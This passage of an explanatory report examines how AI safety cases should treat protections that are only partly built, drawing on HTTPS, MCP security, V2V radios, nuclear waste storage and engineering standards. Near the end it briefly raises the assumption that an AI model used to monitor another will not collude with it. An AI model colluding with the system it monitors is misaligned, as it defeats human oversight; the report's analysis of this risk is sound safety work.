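Browser makers used the same power to spread HTTPS. From July 2018, Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure", which gave website owners an immediate reason to adopt it. Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with finally making HTTPS widespread: free certificates, browser warnings and a US government order that all federal websites support it by the end of 2016. The three came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Without the free certificates, the warnings would have caused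 more resentment.

A government can also act as a gatekeeper if it has enough control over the parties involved. According to Kentik, a company that monitors internet traffic, China was the largest part of the internet without RPKI until its networks registered the vast majority of their routes within weeks. Since they did this so quickly, the technical work must have been manageable all along.

### Will AI infrastructure arrive faster?

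There are good reasons to expect AI infrastructure to do better than this record. Much of it is software, which can spread without waiting for people to replace equipment such as cars. A few large companies build most of the leading models and can agree on a standard quickly. For example, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) came out in November 2024, and OpenAI, a competitor, adopted it four months later. By February 2026 there were more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Bucknall and colleagues note that the internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers.

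AI also makes it easier to write the software that adoption requires. Website owners put off HTTPS partly because it was hard to set up, and a coding agent can now do that kind of work in minutes.

HTTPS, DNSSEC, RPKI and Do Not Track were largely matters of software and configuration, but only HTTPS became widespread, and that took about two decades. DNSSEC and RPKI are still only partly deployed, and Do Not Track was abandoned. Content provenance is an even closer comparison for AI safety infrastructure, because a handful of very large companies control most of the relevant generators and platforms. Their labelling was still patchy in March 2026.

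The speed of MCP's adoption is also less reassuring than it looks, because MCP is a way for agents to do more, and its security has lagged. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study of MCP servers that control who may connect, in which 96.6% of those tested had a flaw in one method of registering new users' software. MCP's designers have since switched to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work. The maintainers of the official server list have postponed scanning the servers' code for hidden threats until a later version.

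In April 2026, the security company OX Security disclosed that one common way of starting an MCP server passes commands to the computer without checking them. Anthropic replied that this was not a flaw in the protocol, which assumes users trust their own settings, and that application developers should add the safeguards. One proposed fix would have required changing every existing server of that type. Bucknall and colleagues say they have not measured whether MCP already has a security deficit, but a deficit would begin this way.

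Writing code faster with AI does little about the other causes of delay. When the White House reviewed RPKI in 2024, it attributed the delay to a lack of understanding, low priority and administrative barriers. An AI assistant might help people understand the technology, but companies still have to decide that the work is worth doing, and governments still have to settle who may issue identities or inspect a data centre. AI-written code also increases the number of agents, tools and files that need protection. If the number of agents doubles while the number with credentials grows by half, the share with credentials falls by a quarter.

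Whether a gatekeeper can force adoption probably predicts which AI infrastructure will arrive first better than the state of the technology does. Nvidia plans to make overseas cloud companies use its tracking tool, and it has leverage similar to Google's over certificates because those companies need its chips. From January, California law will require large platforms to show provenance data. Agent identity on the open web has no comparable enforcer yet, although the companies behind MCP could become one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the official MCP software could warn users when an agent connects to an unverified server, much as browsers warn about unencrypted pages. They add that such pressure works only once a secure method exists, and that many parts of agent security don't have one.

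Relying on gatekeepers would also give a few companies a great deal of power over everyone else's systems. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most internet protocols, lets anyone take part, and a committee of randomly chosen contributors appoints its leaders. A foundation set up by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others has overseen MCP since December 2025, and Bucknall and colleagues find that a small number of industry representatives hold most of the decision-making power. Those representatives could make a security check compulsory much faster than the IETF could, but they would have to be willing to burden their own companies' products.

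## How much protection does half-built infrastructure give?

At 50% coverage, infrastructure can give half of its full protection, a quarter of it or almost none. This depends on how many parties must have it for it to work, and on whether the people it is meant to stop can go elsewhere. Most of the eight dated projects spent years at partial coverage or never got beyond it, so anyone who relies on unfinished infrastructure needs to know how much protection partial coverage gives.

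In the formulas below, $p$ is coverage and $e$ is effectiveness, the share of harm that the infrastructure prevents when everyone who needs it has it.

### When one party is enough

A seat belt protects the person wearing it whatever other drivers do. Suppose 1,000 drivers a year would die without seat belts, a share $p$ of them wear one, and the belt saves a share $e$ of its wearers. It then saves $1{,}000 \times e \times p$ drivers, so the risk falls by

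$$e \times p$$

With airbags and seat belts, half the coverage gives half the protection, and the first buyer benefits as much as the last. *Performance-Based Standards Needed for V2V Communication* (Hopper, 2017), written for ITS America, contrasts vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication with this equipment, which protects drivers from the moment they leave the dealership.

The same formula can apply to a crash between two cars. NHTSA considered fully automated cars that prevent a share $e$ of the crashes they would otherwise have caused. If such cars make up a share $p$ of traffic, both cars in a crash are automated with probability $p^2$, and exactly one is with probability $2p(1-p)$. NHTSA assumed that the automated car would have been at fault in half of the mixed crashes, so the risk falls by $e[p^2 + p(1-p)] = e \times p$. The result is linear because an automated car can avoid its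 own mistakes without help from the other car.

This formula overstates the protection if the riskiest parties join last. Suppose a tenth of phone carriers handle half of all fraudulent calls, and only those carriers lack the protection. Coverage is 90%, but the protection reaches only half of those calls, so the risk falls by $e \times 50\%$.

### When both parties need it

A V2V warning needs a radio in both cars. If the cars meet at random, the first has a radio with probability $p$ and so does the second, so both have one with probability $p \times p$. The risk falls by

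$$e \times p^2$$

| Coverage ($p$) | Share of full protection if one party is enough ($p$) | Share of full protection if both parties need it ($p^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 0.16% |
| 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

About 4% of Chinese vehicles had V2X radios in 2025. At that level of coverage, only one meeting in 625 is between two cars with radios. Raising coverage from 4% to 5% increases the share of protected meetings by 0.09 percentage points, while raising it from 90% to 91% increases that share by 1.81 points, about twenty times as much.

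When the two parties are of different kinds, each kind has its own coverage rate. If half of AI agents carry credentials and a fifth of websites check them, websites check a credential in 10% of visits ($0.5 \times 0.2$).

NHTSA's impact analysis uses the same kind of formula, but counts the share of vehicles with radios ($d$) separately from the share that also have the warning software ($a$). The warning about cross traffic at a junction needs two radios and software in at least one of the cars. The agency's formula, which treats cars and light trucks separately, simplifies to

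$$d^2 - (d-a)^2$$

The first term is the chance that both cars have radios, and the second removes the cases where neither has the software. For 2030, NHTSA expected $d$ to be 55.8% and $a$ to be 33.7%. That gives about 26%, close to the agency's published 26.2%. The left-turn warning needs the software in the turning car, so its rate is $a \times d$, or about 19%. Once every radio comes with the software, both formulas become $p^2$.

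NHTSA also estimated the benefits without a mandate, assuming V2V stayed at 25% of new vehicles, roughly the share priced above $30,000. V2V would then eventually save 62 to 85 lives a year, compared with 987 to 1,366 at full coverage. That is about 6%, as $p^2$ predicts. The benefits shrink much faster than the number of radios to pay for, so this version would have recovered its costs between 2037 and 2055, instead of between 2029 and 2032 under the mandate. These matches confirm that NHTSA used the square of coverage, but they don't show how V2V performs on the road.

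For the maker of a single car, $p^2$ is too low. The driverless car at the blind junction already has its radio, so the chance that it can receive a signal from a hidden car is $p$. At 25% coverage, the maker could expect a signal from one hidden car in four, even though the country as a whole would get only 6.25% of the full benefit.

Cars also don't meet at random. Regional differences could matter a great deal to a half-built network, though NHTSA left them out because it didn't expect them to change the national rate. Suppose half of all driving happens in regions where 50% of cars have radios, and the other half in regions where none do. National coverage is 25%, but both cars have radios in 12.5% of meetings ($0.5 \times 0.5^2$), twice what the formula predicts.

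Cars that share what their sensors detect can give more protection, because a car with a radio can report the position of a car without one. If a hidden car and two others that can see it each have a 25% chance of having a radio, the chance that at least one of the three broadcasts the hidden car's position is 58% ($1 - 0.75^3$). US DOT's *Mathematical Models Forecast Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Enhanced Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) summarises a study in which shared sensor data added some benefit in each of the 30 years after a hypothetical launch. The study assumed that every car already had driver-assistance technology, so its totals are optimistic.

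### When misusers can go elsewhere

A hidden car isn't looking for a junction without V2V, but someone who wants dangerous DNA may well look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Let $s$ be the share of misuse on covered routes that moves to an uncovered one. Out of 1,000 attempts, $1{,}000 \times p$ would have used a covered route. A share $s$ of those move away, and the protection stops a share $e$ of the ones that stay. The risk falls by

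$$e \times p \times (1-s)$$

With 90% coverage and 95% effectiveness, screening would stop 85.5% of attempts if nobody moved. If nine in ten moved, it would stop 8.6%.

But $s$ depends on coverage, since the last few gaps are harder to find. Suppose every supplier that screens refuses the order, and an attacker tries suppliers at random, giving up after ten refusals. The attacker fails only if all ten suppliers screen, which has probability $p^{10}$. That is 0.1% at 50% coverage, 35% at 90% and 90% at 99%. A half-built screening system therefore gives almost no protection against this attacker, and even at 90% coverage the attacker succeeds about two times in three.

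This calculation assumes that a refusal has no consequences for the attacker. If the first supplier to refuse an order also reported it, and the police stopped the attacker before the next attempt, then at 50% coverage half of attackers would fail instead of one in a thousand. Reporting could therefore add more protection than a large increase in coverage, provided the attacker used a traceable identity and somebody acted on the report quickly.

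The formula also treats misuse that moves elsewhere as just as harmful as before. In practice, some people won't look for another route, and others will end up with a worse one. For example, a fraudster blocked by one company may have to use a less capable model. A protection that everyone can avoid may still reduce harm by making misuse slower or less effective, but a developer would need evidence of that reduction.

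### What a missing label tells the viewer

AI labels work by changing what people believe, so their value depends on what a viewer can infer from an image without one. Suppose 300 of 1,000 images are AI-made and the other 700 are real. If 30% of the AI-made images still have a label when someone sees them, 90 are labelled and 210 aren't. If no real image has an AI label, the viewer sees 910 unlabelled images, of which 210, or 23%, are AI-made.

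Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the general result. If $m$ is the share of all images that are AI-made and $p$ is the share of those that keep a label, then

$$P(\text{AI-made} \mid \text{no label}) = \frac{m(1-p)}{m(1-p) + (1-m)}$$

Without any labels, the viewer would put the probability that an image is AI-made at 30%. Labeling 30% of AI-made images lowers that probability for an unlabeled image by only seven points, to 23%. If 67% were labeled, the best rate in the March 2026 audit of social platforms, the probability would be 12%, and if 95% were labeled, it would be 2%.

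An AI label becomes less reliable if some real images carry it by mistake. If 5% of the real images do, there are 35 labelled real images alongside the 90 labelled AI-made ones, so a labelled image has only a 72% chance of being AI-made. The chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made barely changes, rising from 23% to 24%.

A worse problem is that people who want to deceive are more likely to remove labels. Suppose people made 10 of the 300 AI images to deceive, and removed the label from all ten. Even if 95% of the AI images keep their labels, the 15 without one include all ten deceptive images. Viewers have also learned that an unlabelled image is real about 98% of the time, so they may trust the ten fakes more than they would have with no labels at all.

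### Counting the years before it arrives

Suppose some infrastructure would cut a risk by 80%, and it has an even chance of arriving at the end of year three or never. If it arrives, it works for two of the first five years and cuts the total risk over that period by 32% ($0.8 \times 2/5$). If it never arrives, the cut is zero. The average is

$$0.5 \times \frac{2}{5} \times 0.8 = 16\%$$

Nobody experiences a 16% cut. The risk stays at its full level for three years whatever happens, so a safety case with a yearly limit on risk could not count any of the 80% when the system goes into use.

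The calculation also assumes that coverage is complete on the day the infrastructure arrives. If coverage were 25% in year four and 50% in year five, and both parties needed the equipment, the average cut would be only 2.5% ($0.5 \times 0.8 \times (0.0625 + 0.25)/5$).

The risk may not stay constant either. If it doubled every year, about 77% of the five-year total would fall in years four and five, and the average cut would rise to 31%. But the total risk would be about six times as large as with no growth, so far more of it would remain even after the larger cut.

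In *DSRC vs. Waiting for C-V2V*, McGurrin (2017), a consultant, estimated that starting V2V at once with the older radio standard would save roughly 3,800 to 5,200 more lives than waiting five years for its rival, even if the country later switched standards. The estimate relies mostly on NHTSA's figures, which depend on simulated driving.

### How far AI moves during a delay

Delays that were tolerable for railways may be too long for AI. One measure of AI's progress is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At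 that rate, they grow roughly tenfold a year ($2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$).

At that pace, time horizons would triple during a six-month delay like Certificate Transparency's and grow about 100,000-fold during a five-year delay like positive train control's. It is therefore unwise to assume anything about the models that infrastructure will face if it arrives five years late. An agent registry designed around today's agents, for example, might have a very different effectiveness $e$ by then.

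A protection that cuts risk by 80% leaves a fifth of it, so the risk returns to its old level once it has grown fivefold. That takes 2.3 years if the risk doubles every year, and would take about eight months if it grew as fast as time horizons. However, a tenfold longer time horizon doesn't mean ten times the risk, and nobody has a reliable way to convert one into the other.

The growth rate of time horizons seems more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. For a doubling time of around 3.6 months, a change within that range would mean that horizons grow 8- to 13-fold a year. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individuals differ, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in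 either direction.

Some tenfold increases in time horizon are harder to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but outside that range it rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. Current models are well past that range, so a tenfold increase now probably represents more progress than it did when horizons were a few minutes.

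The strongest objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's growth rate, horizons would take about 18 months to grow 33-fold, so a constant gap of that size would give infrastructure builders about 18 extra months. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would give them longer.

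## How do other safety fields treat a protection that does not exist yet?

For decades, US regulators licensed nuclear reactors after finding that a permanent waste repository would be available when the plants needed one, but nobody has built one. In 2012, a federal appeals court threw out the finding because the regulators had not examined what would happen if no repository ever opened. The chemical, car and rail industries have stricter rules, under which engineers either give an absent protection no credit or assign the requirement to a named party, who must confirm that it has been met before the system goes into use.

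### A repository that stayed decades away

A nuclear plant replaces its fuel rods after four to six years. The used rods give off enough radiation to kill someone nearby within minutes, and they stay dangerous for thousands of years. Plants cool them in deep pools of water and later move some into *dry casks*, large containers of steel and concrete. Experts agree that the fuel should eventually go deep underground.

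The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, stated in 1977 that it would not keep licensing them without reasonable confidence that safe disposal was possible and would eventually happen. Two years later, a court asked it to consider whether storage or disposal elsewhere would be available when the licences of two plants ran out, in 2007 and 2009. The NRC answered in 1984 with the first of its Waste Confidence decisions. The background to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014) gives the later versions:

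| Decision | When the NRC expected a repository | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007–2009 | 23–25 |
| 1990 | By 2025 | Up to 35 |
| 1999 | No change | Up to 26 |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | No date |
| 2014 | Most likely within 60 years of the end of a reactor's licence; the Department of Energy planned for 2048 | 34, on the Department's plan |

The years in the 1984 forecast were exactly those in which the two licences would end. The forecast therefore fully answered the court's question, but a plant's need for a repository by a certain date is not evidence that anyone will have built one by then.

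The finding applied to every plant, and opponents of a particular reactor could not dispute it during that reactor's licensing. It had the same effect as an assumption at the top of a GSN diagram.

Congress ordered a repository programme in 1982 and later designated Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the only site. The Department of Energy applied for permission to build there in 2008, after nearly two decades of dispute, and withdrew the application in 2010 after a change of president. *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (Patteson, 2026) reports that the site is still unfinished and abandoned. In December 2010, the NRC replaced its date for a repository with the words "when necessary", so the passing of a particular year could no longer prove its finding wrong. It also doubled the time for which it considered storage at the plants safe, from 30 years after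 a licence ends to 60.

### What the court objected to

Several states, a Native American community and environmental groups sued. Chief Judge Sentelle (2012), in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, applied a law that requires federal agencies to examine the environmental consequences of their major actions.

The NRC had found "reasonable assurance" that a repository would be available. Sentelle accepted that an agency can ignore a harm whose probability is effectively zero, but held that reasonable assurance falls far short of showing that the probability of failure is that low. For any larger risk, the agency has to examine both the likelihood of failure and the damage it would do, and the NRC had examined only the likelihood.

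The NRC replied that an existing table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel already covered the waste. But the table was based on the assumption that a repository would exist, so it could not show what would happen without one. Sentelle wrote that the agency apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository".

The court was just as strict about storage in the pools. The NRC argued that past leaks had done negligible near-term harm to health, that it was dealing with recommended improvements, and that its inspectors would keep watch. Sentelle answered that the earlier leaks might have been harmless by luck, that nobody had tested the improvements, and that an enforcement programme is not scientific evidence that leaks won't do harm. A reviewer could raise the same objections to any safety case that relies on future monitoring.

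The court shared the sceptics' doubts about a repository but did not decide whether the government could build one. The law it applied requires agencies to make informed decisions, not necessarily the best ones. The NRC therefore had to analyse the possibility that no repository would be built, but it did not have to wait for one before licensing more reactors.

The ruling still held up licensing for more than two years. In August 2012, the NRC announced that it would issue no final licences that depended on the finding, although its staff kept reviewing applications. It resumed issuing final licences when a replacement rule took effect in October 2014. The Limerick plant was the first to benefit, with a 20-year extension (Dillon, 2014, *NRC Rule for Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel Takes Effect*).

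### Planning for no repository at all

For the new rule, the NRC studied what would happen if plants stored their fuel for 60 years after their licences ended, for 160 years, or for ever. It considered the 60-year case the most likely, and included the third even though it did not expect it to happen. It also left any prediction about the repository out of the rule's text.

The NRC expected storage at the plants to have small effects in almost every category it examined, including accidents and public health, even if no repository ever opened. The main exceptions were ordinary solid waste and historic and cultural sites, where the effects could be large if new construction disturbed the sites.

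These reassuring results depend on new assumptions. Each site must build a facility for repackaging the fuel, and somebody must replace that facility, the casks and the storage facilities about once every 100 years. Above all, institutions must keep regulating the fuel for as long as it stays on site. The NRC had stopped relying on a repository and begun relying on permanent supervision, which future governments would also have to provide.

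States and environmental groups challenged this assumption, among others, and lost in the D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016). The NRC had acknowledged that a failure of institutional controls would be "catastrophic" but considered the probability "remote", and the court found this reasonable. The court also allowed the NRC to describe the chance of never getting a repository in words instead of giving a number, because the challengers had not shown how anyone could calculate one.

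"Remote" is hard to defend for a period with no end. Suppose the chance that institutions lose control of a site is 0.1% a year (an invented figure). The chance of losing control at least once is then about 6% over 60 years ($1 - 0.999^{60}$), 15% over 160 years and 63% over 1,000 years. The 2014 analysis is still a clear improvement on "when necessary", because a critic can find the assumption, see what it covers and do this calculation.

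The NRC's defenders rightly note that dry casks deteriorate slowly and that plants have stored fuel on site for decades longer than planned. But if storage at the plants is as safe as the NRC believes, the agency could have based its case on that storage from the beginning, without forecasting a repository.

### Where the waste is in 2026

The United States still has no repository for spent nuclear fuel. *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026), a Congressional Research Service analysis, counts 80 sites that store the waste. Twenty-six of them no longer have a running reactor to bring in revenue. The Department of Energy had signed contracts to take the fuel away, and the government has so far paid $12.2 billion in judgments.

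Finland licensed the world's first permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel in October, according to Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026). The license supports the NRC's 2014 conclusion that the technology is feasible and that political agreement is the harder part. The law caps the unopened Yucca Mountain repository at 70,000 metric tons, so it could take at most 74% of the roughly 95,000 metric tons that American plants already hold.

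*Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration wants to move past Yucca Mountain and send waste to states that volunteer. The administration has chosen five states as candidates for storage (Patteson, 2026, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*). Nevada Democrats have reintroduced a bill to end Yucca Mountain's role as the sole repository (Boger, 2026, *Dems look to repeal Yucca Mountain as Trump admin shifts nuclear hopes*). According to Larson, the options under discussion with the five states are interim storage, reprocessing and "innovation campuses", so the talks may not lead to a permanent repository. In 2014, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that developing one would take 25 to 35 years, so a programme that started today would finish between 2051 and 2061, after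 the 2048 target.

The NRC is also rewriting its rules on environmental reviews. In *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), 14 state attorneys general and a Texas county object that the proposal would exclude effects without a reasonable connection to radiological safety or national defence. Spent fuel is a radiological hazard, so a narrower review would presumably still cover its main dangers. A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 18 December for this rule, apparently as the date for the final version. The courts continue to let the NRC settle common questions for all plants at once. In July, an appeals court upheld the NRC's general analysis of severe accidents (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*).

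### Counting only the layers that are installed

Chemical plants and refineries have a stricter rule. In *layer of protection analysis*, engineers estimate how often something could set off a particular accident, then multiply that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed. They may count a safeguard only if it qualifies as an *independent protection layer*.

The guidance to IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, sets four tests for a protection layer. The layer must be specific, meaning it is designed to prevent or limit the particular accident being considered. It must be independent of the other layers and of whatever started the accident. It must be dependable, which normally means it fails at most one time in ten when needed. And it must be auditable, meaning people can inspect and test it. A layer that nobody has installed can't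 pass the last two tests, because there is nothing to test and no reason to believe any claimed failure rate.

Take a fuel tank that could overflow (the figures are invented). The equipment that controls the level fails once in ten years. An alarm then sounds, and one time in ten the operator doesn't respond in time. Finally, an automatic valve shuts off the flow and fails one time in 100. The expected number of overflows a year is

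$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or one in 10,000 years. If the valve is still in a warehouse, it "fails" every time:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.01$$

The plant should now expect an overflow every 100 years, a hundred times as often as the analysis promised.

A forecast that the valve will probably be there in time helps surprisingly little. If there is a 90% chance that workers have installed it by start-up, the average chance of failure is

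$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.109$$

If there is a 10% chance that a valve will not be there, a valve that works 99 times in 100 protects about as well as one that is certain to be there but works only eight times in nine. Even a perfect valve would reduce the chance of failure only to 0.1. Making a reliable layer more reliable therefore helps little until the layer is almost certain to be there.

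An installed layer can also be useless. In December 2005, a tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, after its gauge stuck. An independent switch should have shut off the flow, but nobody had fitted the padlock it needed to hold its test lever in the working position. The explosion injured more than 40 people. British regulators later found that the switch's supplier had not told the installer or the depot's operator what the padlock was for.

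### Handing conditions to the next company

The car and rail industries have formal ways to pass on this kind of information. A chipmaker may sell the same processor to many carmakers without knowing which vehicles will use it. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, lets the chipmaker develop the processor as a *safety element out of context*. The chipmaker writes down its assumptions about the vehicle, for example that a separate "watchdog" chip will restart the processor within ten milliseconds if it freezes.

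The carmaker, as the integrator, has to confirm that each assumption holds in the real vehicle. If the design has no watchdog, the carmaker can add one, ask for a different processor, or show that the vehicle stays safe in some other way. Until it does one of these, the chipmaker's safety work doesn't support any claim about the car. The chipmaker isn't at fault, because it stated openly what the processor needed.

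ISO 26262 also covers "external measures", which are protections outside the system that engineers are analysing. For instance, electronic stability control can help a driver keep control when another part of the chassis fails. Engineers may consider this help when they rate the danger, if stability control is available and sufficiently independent of the failure. A radio network that a government has only proposed would not count as available.

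Rail signalling goes further, because its standard, EN 50129, covers each condition at every stage from the product to the railway line. The safety case for a product lists its *safety-related application conditions*. For example, the maker of a signal controller might require staff to test the backup power every six months. A company that builds the controller into a signalling system must either show in its safety case that it meets this condition or add the condition to its own list. The railway that installs the system on a particular line inherits whatever remains and cannot pass it on, so it must write the test into its maintenance schedule or accept a restriction on how it uses the line.

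The rule makes it hard to lose a condition, but it also makes it easy for a supplier to declare a difficult problem a condition and leave it to the customer. A railway may end up with a very long list of conditions, and the standard doesn't guarantee that anyone at the end of the chain has the money or skill to meet them. An independent assessor has to judge whether someone does before the line opens.

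### Contracts between safety cases

Modern aircraft computers run programs from several suppliers on the same hardware. If one supplier changed its program, a single large safety case for the computer might need extensive rework. In a *modular safety case*, engineers write a separate argument for each module and specify what the module guarantees to others and what it needs from them. They then use a *contract* to match one module's needs to another's guarantees.

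For example, the argument for a cockpit display may depend on a guarantee, given in the operating system's argument, that no other program can overwrite the display's memory. If the operating system's supplier later weakens the guarantee, engineers can follow the contract to every argument that relied on it. GSN has symbols for such modules and contracts, and for a claim whose supporting contract has not been written yet.

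This format makes a missing dependency easy to see. Suppose the maker of the driverless car wrote that it needs 95% of hidden vehicles to broadcast their position. It would then have to find somebody who could guarantee that figure. No carmaker, radio supplier or road authority in the United States could, so the diagram would show a need without a matching guarantee. A contract can't create the missing infrastructure, however, and a guarantee is only as reliable as the evidence its provider has for it.

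### Permission that changes while the system runs

Engineers check most of these conditions before use, but some can change from minute to minute during operation. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, developed *conditional safety certificates* for machines that must cooperate with equipment from other companies, such as a tractor and the implement it pulls. The certificate contains several guarantees, each with its own conditions. While the machine runs, it checks which conditions hold and restricts its behaviour to what they support.

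The driverless car could carry such a certificate for blind junctions. If a trusted roadside sensor reports that the hidden road is clear, the car may cross at 50 km/h. If it receives no report, it must slow to 15 km/h. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is

$$d = 0.5v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6}$$

The car's stopping distance is about 23 metres at 50 km/h and 3.5 metres at 15 km/h. At the lower speed, it can see round the corner in time to stop, so it is safe without the sensor. Each new sensor saves its passengers time by letting it drive faster, and the maker doesn't need to forecast how many sensors there will be.

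Pilots already follow a simple version of this rule. On some satellite-guided approaches, they must abandon the landing and climb away if the receiver can no longer confirm that its position is accurate enough.

A conditional certificate needs a safe fallback and enough time to reach it. If the sensor stops reporting when the car is ten metres from the junction at 50 km/h, the car can't stop in time, so the analysis must show what happens when a condition fails at the worst moment. The car also needs a way to check that the sensor's reports are genuine, because anyone who can forge one can make the car go faster. Conditional certificates have been used mostly in research projects and demonstrations, so there is little evidence of how they perform in everyday use.

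### Who checks the dependency

| Rule | Who checks | When | What happens if the dependency is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued Storage (nuclear waste) | The NRC, for all plants at once | When it revises the rule, for which it has set no schedule | Plants keep the fuel on site |
| Independent protection layer (process plants) | The operator's engineers, with a separate safety assessment | Before start-up, then through regular tests | The layer gets no credit, and the operator needs another way to meet the risk target |
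| Safety element out of context (cars) | The carmaker | While fitting the part into the vehicle's design | The carmaker adds what is missing, changes the part or justifies another design |
| Application conditions (rail) | The author of each higher safety case, with an independent assessor | At each level, and before the line opens | The condition moves up a level; at the top, the railway restricts or delays use |
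| Contract between modules (aircraft and others) | The engineers who combine the modules | During integration and after any relevant change | The claim stays unsupported |
| Conditional certificate (mostly research) | The machine, using rules that an assessor has approved | Continuously | The machine switches to more cautious behaviour |

In every row except the nuclear one, somebody checks the finished system or its actual surroundings. The NRC's rule lets a plant generate waste for its whole working life before anyone knows whether the repository will exist. This is tolerable only because the plants can store the spent fuel in the meantime.

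### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Most of these methods deal with equipment that fails by accident, but people who misuse AI can deliberately look for the weakest layer of protection. Someone skilled enough to beat one layer may well beat the next. Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities, as in the tank example, would then understate the risk.

AI systems also change much faster than the equipment these rules were written for. Spent fuel becomes cooler and less radioactive with age, so a repository that opens 20 years late faces a hazard much like the one its designers planned for. AI time horizons are growing, so a late AI safeguard may face a greater hazard than its designers planned for. A railway can reassess a signalling system after each significant change. Doing the same for a model that is updated every few weeks would mean almost continuous reassessment, and a dependency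 confirmed in March might no longer be enough in June.

The largest difference is who can refuse permission to proceed. The NRC's halt mattered because nobody can operate a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence. In most places, an AI developer needs no such permission to release a model, so the developer decides whether a missing dependency should delay it. Customers could partly replace a regulator, as they do in the car industry. Carmakers demand ISO 26262 evidence from their suppliers, even where no regulator requires it, because they are responsible for the finished car. A bank or hospital that buys an AI system could make similar demands. But someone who downloads an open-weight model to a laptop has no safety department to receive a list of conditions and may not want to follow it.

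AI developers have an advantage over the nuclear industry here. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict a feature within minutes if an outside protection disappears, whereas a nuclear plant can't take back the fuel it has already used. The company loses that option once it publishes the model's weights.

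## How should an AI safety case treat a missing dependency?

A safety case should count only coverage measured today, and should limit the system to uses that are safe enough at that coverage. The developer can still plan for infrastructure that doesn't exist yet, but that plan belongs in the conditions for expanding the system's use later, not in the estimate of how safe the system is now.

In practice, the developer should take seven steps, in this order:

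1. List everything outside the system that the argument needs.
2. Record who owns each item and how far it has got.
3. Remove each item and check whether the main claim still holds.
4. Give credit only for the coverage measured today.
5. Turn whatever the argument still needs into conditions of use.
6. Where the system can't yet meet a condition, choose a substitute that exists or a narrower deployment.
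7. Set an expiry date, and monitor the dependencies until then.

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI agent that buys goods from online shops for its users. (All figures here are invented.) The developer has agreed with its insurer that the agent may cause at most 1.5 serious incidents a year, such as a large unauthorised purchase. With only the developer's own controls, the agent would cause 2 a year. If every shop checked the agent's identity and spending limit against a complete registry, the checks would prevent 70% of those incidents and leave 0.6 ($2 \times 0.3$).

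The first draft of the safety case claims that the agent stays within its limit and assumes that "shops check agents against a shared registry", but the shops that check handle only 20% of the agent's purchases.

### Listing the dependencies

Barrett and colleagues made such a list for the imaginary robotics company in their 2026 trial. They drew a boundary around the system they wanted to assure, then named what the case "relies on but doesn't assure". These were the AI model as its maker supplies it, the internet and wider network, the company's corporate functions, the legal and regulatory environment, and the person who makes the decision.

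The list is a good start, but it gives no owner or status for any entry, and "the internet" is too broad to test. It helps to split each entry until it has one owner and one coverage figure that somebody can measure. For the purchasing agent, the result might look like this:

| Dependency | Owner | Status | Measured today | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops check agents against a registry | A trade association and the shops | Partly deployed | 20% of the agent's purchases | 2 incidents a year |
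| The underlying AI model | The model's supplier | Operating | Tests of the current version | The agent can't run |
| Refunds for disputed payments | The card network | Operating | All card purchases | Same number of incidents, but users lose more money |
| A law that makes shops check | The legislature | Proposed | None | No change today |

Barrett and colleagues also suggest asking whether a case is coherent only because its author narrowed the system boundary. Moving the registry outside the boundary would simplify the diagram without reducing the number of incidents the agent causes.

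Stelling and colleagues gave one company's framework half marks for outlining its assumptions, because the company acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but didn't specify them. They also wanted evidence for each assumption. For example, an argument that relies on one AI model to monitor another may assume that the two won't collude.

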